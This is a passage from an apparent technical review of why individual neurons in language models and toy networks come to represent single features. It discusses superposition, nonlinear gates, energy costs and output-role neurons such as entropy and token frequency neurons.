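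Ignoring a feature that is active on 10 percent of inputs adds as much to the loss as ignoring one that is active on 0.1 percent and has a coefficient about 9.7 times as large. But vᵢ is about ten times as large for the common feature, so it would get its own dimension first. In the two-feature ReLU calculation, by contrast, making the second feature rarer didn't help the first get its own dimension. Guo and colleagues found some support for an effect of frequency in the ReLU model, where more frequent features took up more of the hidden space even though all errors had equal weight. However, those features got larger shares of a space in superposition, not whole dimensions.

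The quadratic model doesn't explain dedicated neurons either, even though its neurons are nonlinear. The network adds up the squares with equal weights, and a sum of squares doesn't change when the axes rotate. A feature with a capacity of 1 can therefore lie in any direction, as in the model of Elhage and colleagues, and doesn't have to line up with a neuron.

### What importance would mean in a language model

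Features of language are mostly rare, so the large-kurtosis limit probably applies. In that limit, the number of dedicated dimensions depends heavily on how importance is distributed. For example, in a layer that represents a million features in 4,096 dimensions, about 470 features get their own dimension if importance falls in proportion to 1/rank, and about 2,050 do if it falls in proportion to 1/rank². *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* assumes such a power law in its allocation model for growing networks, but doesn't measure importance.

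Measuring vᵢ is difficult in a language model. In the quadratic model, vᵢ is part of the task, so it is set before the network exists. For a language model, the obvious substitute is to remove a feature from the trained network (ablation) and record how much the loss rises, but the result depends on how well the network represents that feature.

The example with k = 11 shows how misleading this can be. Representing the feature with importance 2 perfectly, rather than leaving it out, lowers the loss by 40. Doing the same for the feature with importance 0.6 lowers it by 3.6. If we delete the first feature's direction from the optimal network and readjust only the constant, the loss rises by 40, but if we do this for the second feature, it rises by only 0.9. The second increase is small because the network was already representing that feature poorly, and deleting it also removes its interference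 with the others. A real ratio of 11 to 1 therefore looks like 43 to 1. Having a dedicated dimension would make a feature appear more important than it is.

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sparse sums of many learned directions, lead to a similar problem. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses them to estimate how a trained network divides its capacity among features. It counts features that activate more often or more strongly as taking up more capacity. This may describe the division reasonably well, but it can't also explain it, because the weight given to each feature comes from the same activations that importance is supposed to explain.

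Checking whether all shared features have equal marginal values wouldn't settle the question either. If the budget argument's assumptions hold, these values are equal in any network at a minimum of its loss, however important each feature is.

A better measure would not depend on the network under study. Frequency is easy to count in text for any property that a program can label, such as whether the previous token contains a comma. To estimate how useful the property is, one could train two otherwise identical predictors, give only one of them the label, and compare their losses. Repeating this with different amounts of noise in the label would show how the benefit varies with capacity, since capacity is a squared correlation between a feature and its reading. The result would still depend on the other information available to the predictor. For example, a label marking text as French would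 help little if the predictor already had the previous ten words.

An experiment could avoid part of this problem by changing the training text instead. Researchers could make one property more frequent or more predictive, then retrain the model from several random seeds. If the property's direction overlapped less with the others, that would be evidence that a feature's importance causes the model to dedicate capacity to it. The researchers would still need to know the other directions, because the formula for one feature's capacity includes all of them.

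## The nonlinear gate explanation: why a feature would line up with one neuron

Importance and capacity can explain why a feature gets its own dimension, but in every model so far that dimension could point in any direction. The gate explanation gives a reason for it to point along a neuron's axis. If the network needs the nonlinear function σ to compute something about one feature, other features on the same neuron interfere with that computation.

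### Rotating the features before a ReLU

In the earlier layer with two neurons, features A and B pointed either along the axes or, after a 45-degree rotation, along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Without a gate, the rotation lost no information. If each neuron has a ReLU and the features are never negative, the ReLU changes nothing when the features lie on the axes. But in the rotated layout, A = 1 and B = 2 give (−0.71, 2.12), which the ReLU turns into (0, 2.12). A = 0 and B = 3 give (−2.12, 2.12), which also becomes (0, 2.12), so later layers cannot tell the two inputs apart. Whenever B is larger than A, the output depends only on their sum.

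*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out which changes of axes an activation function σ allows. It allows a matrix M if there is another matrix N for which σ(Mx) = Nσ(x) for every x, so that later weights can undo the change. For ReLU, the only invertible matrices allowed are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. *Relative Representations* (2024) describes the same combination of reordering and rescaling for GELU, the activation function in GPT2.

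In the two-neuron example, however, a bias can easily cancel the ReLU's effect. If neither feature exceeds 1, a bias of 0.71 on the first neuron keeps its input from going negative, and the next layer can subtract the bias. The ReLU then passes its input through unchanged, and the rotated layout works as well as the aligned one. A nonlinear gate therefore favors aligning features with neurons only if the network can't avoid the gate's effect or can use it.

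### A hidden layer with a gate it does not need

Elhage and colleagues tested this by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The task was still to reconstruct the input. The model had ten features and five neurons, and each feature was 75 percent as important as the one before. Such small models were hard to optimise, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss.

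| Frequency of each feature | Clean neurons | What the other neurons represent |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 or more | 5 | – |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | Three features on two neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | Five features on three neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | Six features on four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | Eight features on five neurons |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | Each feature on a pair of neurons |

At frequencies between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each have their own neuron. The next three share two neurons, along the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The ReLU turns these into (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), a binary code in which each feature is represented by which neurons are active. The neuron axes therefore affect how features are arranged even when they share neurons. At the lowest frequencies, each feature is represented by a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs, enough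 for all ten features.

Elhage and colleagues point out a serious flaw in their own model. Reconstruction doesn't benefit from a ReLU in the hidden layer, so the model learns to bypass it when it can. When they gave the hidden neurons biases, training made all the biases positive, and the neurons behaved linearly. Without biases but with enough features, the model used the average of many features in place of a bias. This is partly why they chose such a small model. GPT2's MLP layers have both biases and a great many features, so they could bypass the gate in either way if it were useless. The experiment shows that features align with neurons when the network can't bypass the gate, which is weaker than what the explanation needs.

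### Computing absolute values

Their next model has a real use for the gate. Each active feature takes a value between −1 and 1, and the network has to output its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons can compute this exactly, one for positive values and one for negative values:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The input and output weights are now separate, so h = ReLU(W₁x) and y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b). With three features and six neurons, training produced this solution, apart from differences in scale between the input and output weights.

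ReLU neurons can compute |x₁| exactly only if at least one of them takes its input from x₁ alone. As a function of two features, x₁ and x₂, |x₁| bends only along the line x₁ = 0. A ReLU neuron's output bends only where its input crosses zero, so a neuron that responds to a mixture of x₁ and x₂ bends along a different line. A weighted sum of such neurons therefore can't equal |x₁| everywhere, whatever the output weights are.

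This is the strongest form of alignment in any of these models, but it depends on the two features sometimes appearing together. If they never do, the network only has to be right when one of them is zero, and this formula is enough:

⅔|2x₁ + x₂| − ⅓|x₁ + 2x₂|

The combined output of the four ReLU neurons equals |x₁| when x₂ is zero, and zero when x₁ is zero, although each neuron responds to both features. It fails when both features are active with opposite signs. For example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 gives one third instead of 1. A nonlinear task therefore penalizes mixing only on inputs that contain both features, which are rare when features are sparse.

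The larger runs fit this. Elhage and colleagues trained the model with 100 features and 40 neurons, with each feature 80 percent as important as the one before. Forty neurons can compute the absolute values of 20 features exactly, and the twentieth feature is about a seventieth as important as the first. When each feature was active on all inputs or on 30 percent of them, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10 percent, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 3 percent, a few highly polysemantic neurons represented features of low importance. At 1 percent, more neurons were highly polysemantic, but those for the most important features still tended to be monosemantic. At 0.1 percent, all neurons were highly polysemantic.

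Clean neurons persist at much lower frequencies here than in the reconstruction model, where none were left at 8 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of needing the gate, because the two models also differ in size and in how fast importance falls.

### Sharing a neuron unequally

In the absolute-value model, many neurons have a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more others. Elhage and colleagues looked more closely at one arrangement of this kind, which they call asymmetric superposition. A neuron has the input weights [2, −½] and the output weights [½, 2], so

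h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

and the neuron adds ½h to the first output and 2h to the second. If only the first feature is active, with x₁ = 1, then h = 2. The first output is 1, which is correct, but the second is 4 and should be 0. If only the second is active, with x₂ = −1, then h = ½. The second output is 1, which is correct, and the first is off by only ¼. With weights [1, −1] and [1, 1], each feature would cause an error of 1 in the other's output. The unequal weights protect the first feature at the second's expense.

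A second neuron corrects most of the errors. Suppose its activation is ReLU(x₁) and its weight on the second output is −4. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the second output becomes 4 − 4 = 0, and if the inhibition is stronger than necessary, the final ReLU removes the negative result. The remaining errors come from inputs that contain both features. When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the first neuron has an activation of 1.5, and the two neurons together add 3 − 4 = −1 to the second output. This cancels the correct value of 1 that another neuron would supply for positive x₂.

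When only one of the two features is active, the first can raise the shared neuron's activation to 2 and the second only to ½. Anyone who looked only at the inputs with the highest activations would conclude that the neuron represents just the first feature, even though its output weight for the second is four times as large.

### How a negative bias turns a neuron into a detector

Gates are also useful for features that earlier layers have already computed. The comma neuron in GPT2-medium is probably an example, since it mainly has to separate information about the previous token from everything else in the residual stream.

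A negative bias sets a threshold that filters out weak interference, as the negative output biases do in the first toy model of Elhage and colleagues. With b = −0.3, the neuron ReLU(w · x + b) outputs zero until w · x exceeds 0.3. If three unrelated features each contribute 0.1, the output is still zero. If the neuron's own feature contributes 1, the output is 0.7. A higher threshold can detect combinations of features. If two features contribute 1 each and the bias is −1, the neuron is active only when both are present.

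Thresholds favour alignment because they reduce the activation of every neuron that a feature uses. Suppose a feature has size 1 and each of four neurons has a bias of −0.3. If the feature aligns with one neuron, (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0.7, 0, 0, 0). If it is spread evenly, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which has a length of 0.4. With a bias of −0.5, the spread-out feature disappears, while the aligned one keeps half its size.

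The inputs of the recurring neurons in GPT2 are consistent with this explanation. Researchers have also brought neurons closer to representing one feature each by changing the initial bias, though this is as much evidence about the effect of training history as about the effect of gates.

### The energy cost of mixing

So far, the problem with mixing has been errors in the output. Work on the brain suggests another problem, which exists even if the layer represents everything perfectly. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) consider neurons whose activity, like a firing rate or the output of a ReLU, can't be negative. They ask which representation uses the least energy, measured as the average sum of squared activities.

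Suppose two independent factors vary between −1 and 1. If each has its own neuron with a weight of 1, each neuron needs a bias of 1 to keep its activity from going below zero, and the squared biases add up to 2. If the weights are rotated to (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the variance of the activities stays the same, but each neuron's weighted sum can fall to −1.4. Each neuron then needs a bias of 1.4, and the squared biases add up to 3.92.

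More generally, let Mⱼₖ be the weight of factor k on neuron j, and let every factor have variance σ² and range from −a to a. If the total variance of the neurons is fixed at C, and the biases are as small as possible, the energy is

E‖z‖² = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

The last term is zero only if no neuron has weights on two factors, so in every minimal-energy representation each neuron responds to at most one factor. Several neurons may still respond to the same factor.

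A second theorem extends this to a layer that receives mixtures of the factors and has to predict the data exactly from its activity. It requires the mixing directions to be orthogonal and equally long, and the total size of the readout weights to be fixed. In a correction to the published version, Whittington and colleagues add that the activity must be a linear function of the factors. They show that the theorem is false without this condition by giving a nonlinear, mixed representation that predicts the data just as well with half the energy of the best linear one. This limits how far the theorem can explain neurons in nonlinear networks, where the evidence is only experimental. In their experiments with small networks, neurons became selective for single factors only when all the constraints were in place. A penalty that merely encouraged sparse activity did not have this effect, so they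 attribute the ReLU's effect to nonnegativity.

The factors don't have to be independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derive an exact condition for linear autoencoders that have nonnegative activity, perfect reconstruction and more neurons than sources (their term for factors). With each source sⱼ shifted to a mean of zero and its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum, each neuron in the optimal representation responds to at most one source if and only if, for every nonzero set of weights w,

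(min w · s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

The minima and the averages, shown in angle brackets, are over the whole dataset. For two uncorrelated sources between −1 and 1, and weights of 1, the right side is 2. If both sources can be −1 at once, the left side is 4 and the condition holds for these weights. If they never are, and the sum never falls below −1.2, the left side is 1.44 and mixing saves energy. A simpler sufficient condition is that each source can reach its minimum when any other source is at its own minimum or maximum.

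The condition was accurate enough that removing one critical data point switched the optimal representation from separate to mixed. Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendency in nonlinear ReLU networks, where removing the corners of the data mixed the neurons much more than adding correlations that left the corners in place.

Saving energy is unlikely to be the main reason language models have clean neurons. Suppose two features of text are zero when absent and 1 when present, and share a neuron with equal positive weights. The neuron needs no bias, and it uses more energy than two separate neurons only when both features are present. If each feature is present independently on a fraction p of inputs, sharing uses a fraction p more energy, so features present on 1 percent of inputs need only 1 percent more. The theory also assumes more neurons than sources, so it leaves out competition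 for neurons. In the problem that Dorrell and colleagues study, only the penalty on activity drives the separation. Machine learning often penalises large weights but, as Whittington and colleagues note, less often penalises activity.

### Changing the activation function

If gates cause alignment, changing the gate should change which directions the features line up with. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this on small image autoencoders by applying the activation function along axes other than the neurons' own. In one model, 24 neurons had a tanh function acting along 48 directions. After training, the activations clustered around those directions and not around the neuron axes. The measured layer had no activation function directly before it, so training had to produce the clusters through the weights.

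In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compared ordinary tanh, which acts on each coordinate separately, with an alternative that treats all directions equally. The alternative applies tanh to the length of the whole vector and leaves its direction unchanged. The two functions are identical along the neuron axes. Representations tended to form discrete clusters with ordinary tanh and to stay continuous with the alternative.

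These are the cleanest causal tests of the claim that the nonlinearity makes the axes special. They provide less evidence about dedicated neurons, because activations can cluster around an axis even if that axis doesn't represent a single feature. Bird found some neurons that each matched one recognisable category, but these were in small networks trained on simple images.

The best-known intervention in language models came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers with

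SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where each neuron's input is multiplied by its share of the softmax over the layer, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. A feature of size 4 on one axis, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The same feature spread evenly, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 1. This is a stronger push towards the axes than a ReLU gives.

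The researchers trained models from 1 to 64 layers with and without the new function. Some of them then looked at 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model the neurons came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the new function raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. At 64 layers the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent, a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be chance.

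With SoLU alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the activations to a standard size, after the SoLU. But the LayerNorm also makes small activations large again, so a feature that SoLU has shrunk because it was spread over many neurons can still reach the next layer. The researchers suspected that this was happening in their models. When one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", unrelated text was much more common among the weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and he knew which examples were which.

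The LayerNorm also complicates the comparison. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so the new activation function may account for only part of the gain. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to whether its weaker ones are also easy to interpret. It still seems fairly certain that changing the architecture can make the strongest activations of many neurons easier to interpret. Models with SoLU but no extra LayerNorm performed worse, which suggests that they needed features that didn't fit on single neurons.

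Ordinary language models may also use their neuron axes more than this suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders are, and uses those neurons to trace the computations behind a model's output. That would be surprising if features had no tendency to align with the axes. However, a computation can involve few neurons even if each of them also takes part in other computations.

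### Which features get the neurons?

A nonlinear gate favors lining features up with neurons, but it does so for every feature, and there aren't enough neurons for all of them. In the absolute-value model, every feature needs the gate equally because the task is the same for each, yet the more important features get dedicated neurons while the others share. The gate therefore can't explain by itself which features get their own neurons. Importance and frequency determine which features get their own dimension, and the gate makes that dimension line up with a neuron.

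In a stronger version of this explanation, the gate would also determine which features get dedicated neurons, with those that need more nonlinear computation getting them first. One experiment by Whittington and colleagues seems to count against this. They cubed mixtures of factors and trained a network with five hidden layers on the results, so the network had to undo the cubing before it could recover the factors. The early layers, which did this nonlinear computation, had mixed neurons, and selective neurons appeared only in later layers. But each input was itself a mixture, so an early neuron that tracked a single input would also count as mixed, which makes the result weak evidence either way.

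A direct test would give one network two kinds of features, equally important and equally frequent, and require it to output the absolute value of one kind and copy the other. If features get dedicated neurons because they need the gate, the absolute-value features should get most of those neurons. This explanation probably can't account for every dedicated neuron, because some recurring neurons in language models respond to one particular token or position, information that seems to need no gate.

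## The output role explanation: neurons that raise or lower token scores, or set confidence

A neuron also has output weights, which affect the prediction almost directly in the last layers of a language model. According to the output role explanation, this is why some neurons are dedicated to a single feature.

A neuron's output weights are fixed, so it changes the same token scores in the same proportions every time it is active. Two neighbouring middle layers can learn any code that works for both, but a late neuron has to work with the token directions in the unembedding matrix, which are the same for the whole network. If one late neuron were used for two unrelated groups of tokens, it would raise the scores of both whenever either was likely, and few or no layers would remain to correct the error before the prediction.

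The fixed output vector and the shared token directions follow from the architecture. Gurnee and colleagues add evidence that many late neurons act on coherent groups of tokens, but they don't claim that this is why the neurons are clean. That explanation is an inference, and it is incomplete on its own because, on the output side, a neuron's axis is no more special than any other direction. If a is the vector of a layer's activations, the layer adds W_out a to the residual stream. This equals (W_out Oᵀ)(Oa) for any rotation O, so the rest of the network receives the same vector whether one neuron or a combination of many carried the signal.

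The output role can therefore explain which directions a layer writes, but explaining why a single neuron writes one of them also requires the gate. A neuron is the smallest part of the layer with its own gate, so if years should become more likely only in certain contexts, one neuron can both detect those contexts and raise the scores of year tokens.

### Reading a neuron's effect from its weights

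Multiplying the unembedding matrix by a neuron's output weights (W_U w_out) gives one number for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT2's vocabulary. Each number estimates how much that token's score changes when the neuron's activation rises by one. This method, called logit attribution, uses only the model's weights and no text.

Logit attribution is an approximation for two reasons. It leaves out whatever later layers do with a neuron's output, and it treats the divisor in the LayerNorm before the unembedding as constant. That divisor is the standard deviation of the residual stream, which each neuron changes a little. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from treating it as constant for the attention heads of GPT2-small. The average error was 49 percent of the average size of the true direct effect. The error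 for single neurons may be different, but logit attribution is probably safer for sorting neurons into types than for predicting exactly what one of them does.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues ran their automatic tests on these estimated effects instead of on activations. The tests label tokens by properties such as containing a digit, and they revealed several recurring patterns. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a coherent group of tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged. One in GPT2-medium raises the scores of integers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of a coherent group, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron divides the whole vocabulary in two. One of these raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest, so it roughly favours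 starting a new word over continuing the current one.

The distribution of a neuron's effects on token scores is enough to detect these patterns. Suppose a neuron raises 250 tokens by the same amount and leaves the rest alone. The 50,257 effects then have a kurtosis of about 200, against 3 for a bell curve, and a skew of about 14. If the neuron lowers the 250 tokens instead, the kurtosis is the same and the skew is −14. If it raises half the vocabulary by that amount, the kurtosis is only 1 and the skew is zero, but the variance is about 50 times as large. So high kurtosis with positive skew indicates a prediction neuron, high kurtosis with negative skew a suppression neuron, and high variance a partition neuron. Real neurons also shift other tokens slightly, which makes the numbers less extreme. Some of this is unavoidable because 50,257 token directions in 1,024 dimensions have to overlap.

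Gurnee and colleagues calculated these statistics for every neuron in five copies of GPT2-medium trained from different random seeds. In all five, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until suppression neurons suddenly become much more common at the very end. GPT2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, which could have produced this pattern artificially, so the researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same results. Almost all the late neurons that recur across seeds are one of these types.

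Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to Microsoft's Phi models. They also applied the unembedding after every layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This provisional prediction barely approaches the final one in the first half of the network, and starts to do so at about the depth where prediction neurons appear. They suggest that the layers after the midpoint turn features of the text into candidate tokens, and that the last layers remove whatever would add noise to the choice.

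The pattern also seems to develop during training. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tracked the kurtosis of neurons' effects on the vocabulary during OLMo-2 7B's training. Kurtosis rose sharply early on and became concentrated in the middle and final layers.

Looped models, which run the same block of layers several times, help separate the effect of depth from that of closeness to the output. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that in most of the looped models it examined, prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the final part, which runs only once. In one model, Ouro, some are in the repeated block, so the first layers of each later pass have to convert the result back from a token-like form. This fits the idea that writing token scores too early creates extra work.

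But depth is weaker evidence for the explanation than it appears. Logit attribution is least accurate for early neurons, so it may miss a clean neuron whose output goes to other layers. Neurons like the comma neuron are most common far from the output, so a direct effect on the prediction can't be necessary for a clean response. Prediction neurons also become common with up to a dozen layers left, and any of those layers could correct their errors, so the claim that nothing can remove interference strictly applies only to the last layer.

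### How much a wrong push costs

Even in the last layer, an unwanted change doesn't always do much harm, because the softmax still follows. Suppose a neuron is active for a good reason and also adds δ to the logits of an unrelated group of tokens. If the model would otherwise have given that group exactly the right total probability, q, the expected loss rises by

ln(1 − q + q e^δ) − qδ

| Correct probability q of the unrelated group | Extra loss when the neuron adds 2 | Extra loss when it subtracts 2 |
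|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.423 | 0.210 |
| 0.01 | 0.042 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Suppose the next token is a year half the time, but the model gives years a probability of only 0.12. A neuron that adds 2 to their logits corrects this and lowers the average loss by 0.43 nats. Now suppose the same neuron also adds 2 to the logit of an opening parenthesis. In a citation, where either a year or a parenthesis could follow the author's name, the parenthesis might have a probability of 0.2, and the error would cancel almost the whole gain. If the neuron instead raised second-person pronouns in a history book, where their probability is perhaps 0.001, the error would cancel about 1 percent of the gain.

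Two groups of tokens can share a neuron with little added loss if they are rarely plausible in the same place, because the softmax makes errors on improbable tokens matter little. Similarly, features in the toy models can share a dimension if they never appear together, because the ReLU removes negative interference. Wrongly lowering the scores of improbable tokens adds only about a quarter as much loss as wrongly raising them by the same amount. If output neurons stay clean because this avoids interference, suppression neurons should be somewhat less clean than prediction neurons, other things being equal.

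### Neurons that change confidence

Some last-layer neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. This is odd because a last-layer neuron can only act by changing the scores, and weight decay would normally shrink such large weights unless they lowered the loss.

Gurnee and colleagues found one such neuron in GPT2-medium, L23.945 (neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer). Its weights have the 15th largest norm in the model, and its estimated effects on the logits have the lowest variance of any neuron. They call it an entropy neuron, after the measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread.

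It works through the LayerNorm. If x is the final residual stream vector and s is the standard deviation of its entries, then, leaving out learned constants,

logits = W_U (x − mean) / s

When the neuron is active, it adds a long vector to x. The unembedding maps this vector almost to zero, so W_U(x − mean) barely changes. But the vector increases s, which shrinks all the logits by the same factor.

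Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 after rounding. If s doubles, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident, and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83. To double s, the neuron has to add a vector about 1.7 times as long as the existing one, if the two are at right angles, so its weights must be large.

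To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly high values and compared the effect with that of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The LayerNorm's divisor rose sharply, the entropy increased, and the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Another neuron, L22.2882, has almost opposite output weights (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising its activation lowered both the divisor and the entropy, presumably because it cancels part of what the residual stream already contains in that direction. The researchers warn that fixing an activation doesn't show how the model normally uses the neuron. In some cases, a higher activation of L23.945 lowered the entropy.

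*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. Stolfo and colleagues split the unembedding of GPT2-small into 768 perpendicular directions and measured how strongly each one affects the logits. The effect drops sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, leaving about a dozen directions that barely affect any token's score, which they call an effective null space. The output weights of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely within these 12 directions, whereas a random vector would have about an eighth of its length there.

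They also separated the two ways a neuron can affect the loss. First they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded how much the loss changed, which gives the total effect. Then they did the same while holding the LayerNorm's divisor at its original value, which gives the direct effect. For 100 random neurons in GPT2-small, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

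In GPT2-small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect went through the LayerNorm, compared with only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Training settings may partly explain the difference. The version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, had a more pronounced null space than the version trained without it.

In ordinary text, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT2-small seems to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues prevented its activation from rising above its average and compared the losses token by token. They found that the neuron normally raises the loss slightly when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The neuron is also unusually active when a passage repeats and the model becomes very sure of the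 next token. Limiting its activation during a repeated passage reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 percent.

The argument from interference is stronger for entropy neurons than for neurons that affect groups of tokens. A neuron shared between years and pronouns does little harm because the wrong tokens are usually improbable. Confidence matters for every prediction, so an unwanted change to it could do harm in any context. If a neuron with such large weights also served an unrelated purpose, it would make the model more or less confident each time it activated for that purpose. This is again an inference, because no one created a shared entropy neuron in these experiments to test it.

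### What happens without the LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through the LayerNorm, they should stop working when its changing divisor becomes a constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this by replacing the divisors one LayerNorm at a time, training the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adapt. Loss increased only slightly in all four sizes of GPT2.

In OpenAI's original GPT2-medium, replacing the activation of each of the three strongest entropy neurons with its average noticeably changed the loss, most of all for neuron 3144. (Gurnee and colleagues used retrained copies of GPT2, so their neuron numbers don't correspond to these.) The effect on loss disappeared in the model without LayerNorm. It was also weaker in a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorm, so the extra training explains part of the drop.

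The altered model was overconfident, as expected if it had lost a way to lower its confidence. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034 from about 0.019. (The paper prints the original model's figure as 0.0019, but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the loss of these neurons alone cannot explain such a large increase in overconfidence.

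This is good evidence for how entropy neurons work, but it doesn't show why they formed. After 500 steps of extra training, the same three neurons no longer did anything, yet they still met the criteria for entropy neurons, with large weights and an even effect on all logits. So a neuron's current role doesn't always explain its current weights. A stronger test would be to train models without LayerNorm from the start and check whether such neurons ever appear.

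Further training leaves entropy neurons in place in other models too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. It used weights to select ten entropy neurons in each model's last MLP layer and found a high overlap between the two versions. It concludes that entropy neurons can't explain why the versions differ in confidence. That may be too strong, because a neuron can have the same output weights in both versions but be active on different inputs.

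### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues discovered another kind of neuron that affects confidence. Without any information about the context, a model's best prediction is how often each token occurs in text. When Pythia 410M is more uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its prediction, that prediction tends to be closer to the token frequencies in its training data.

To look for neurons that adjust scores by token frequency, Stolfo and colleagues took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average, which gives a direction in logit space. They then replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its average, both normally and with the logits' component along this direction held fixed. For some neurons, much of the effect on the loss disappeared when that component was fixed. These neurons change the scores of common and rare tokens in opposite directions,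 in proportion to log frequency. They also found such neurons in GPT2-small and Pythia 1B.

Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M, for example, brings the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies when it is active. Surprisingly, it does this by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. This suggests that the model usually predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

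A token frequency neuron affects the whole vocabulary, so a researcher looking for a short list of related tokens would probably call it polysemantic. But its effect is easy to describe with one number per token. Whether a late neuron looks monosemantic therefore depends on which descriptions of its output the researcher tries.

### A clean output does not show a clean input

So far, the evidence for clean output neurons comes mainly from their output weights. A neuron that raises only the scores of year tokens could still be active in several unrelated kinds of text, and logit attribution would not show this.

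One reply is that the relevant feature is a property of the upcoming output. For example, a year may follow "in", a copyright sign or an author's name. A neuron that responds to all three is still monosemantic if the feature is "the next token is likely to be a year". The activations partly support this. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons suppressing a group of tokens are active far more often when the next token belongs to that group, so their inputs are at least related to their outputs. But this difference in rates doesn't rule out that a neuron is also active where a year could not plausibly come next.

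The softmax calculation shows why training might leave such stray activity in place. If a neuron adds 2 to the logits of year tokens when their total probability is 0.001, the expected loss rises by only 0.004. Training therefore creates little pressure to remove stray activations unless they are frequent. A clean output can even reduce the harm from a mixed input, because the neuron disturbs fewer tokens.

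Neurons with clear outputs can also differ in how their input weights relate to their output weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts neurons into six classes by this relationship. In OLMo-7B, it found a prediction or suppression neuron in every class. The researchers picked these neurons for their clear outputs, so the examples show that each combination exists, but not how common it is.

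OLMo and Llama models raise a further difficulty, because their MLP layers have a different form:

MLP(x) = W_out(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x))

Here ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, and its activation is the product of two numbers, one from each set. The second number can be negative, so the same neuron can raise the scores of year tokens on one input and lower them on another. In these models, we can't tell from the skew of the output weights alone whether a neuron predicts or suppresses tokens.

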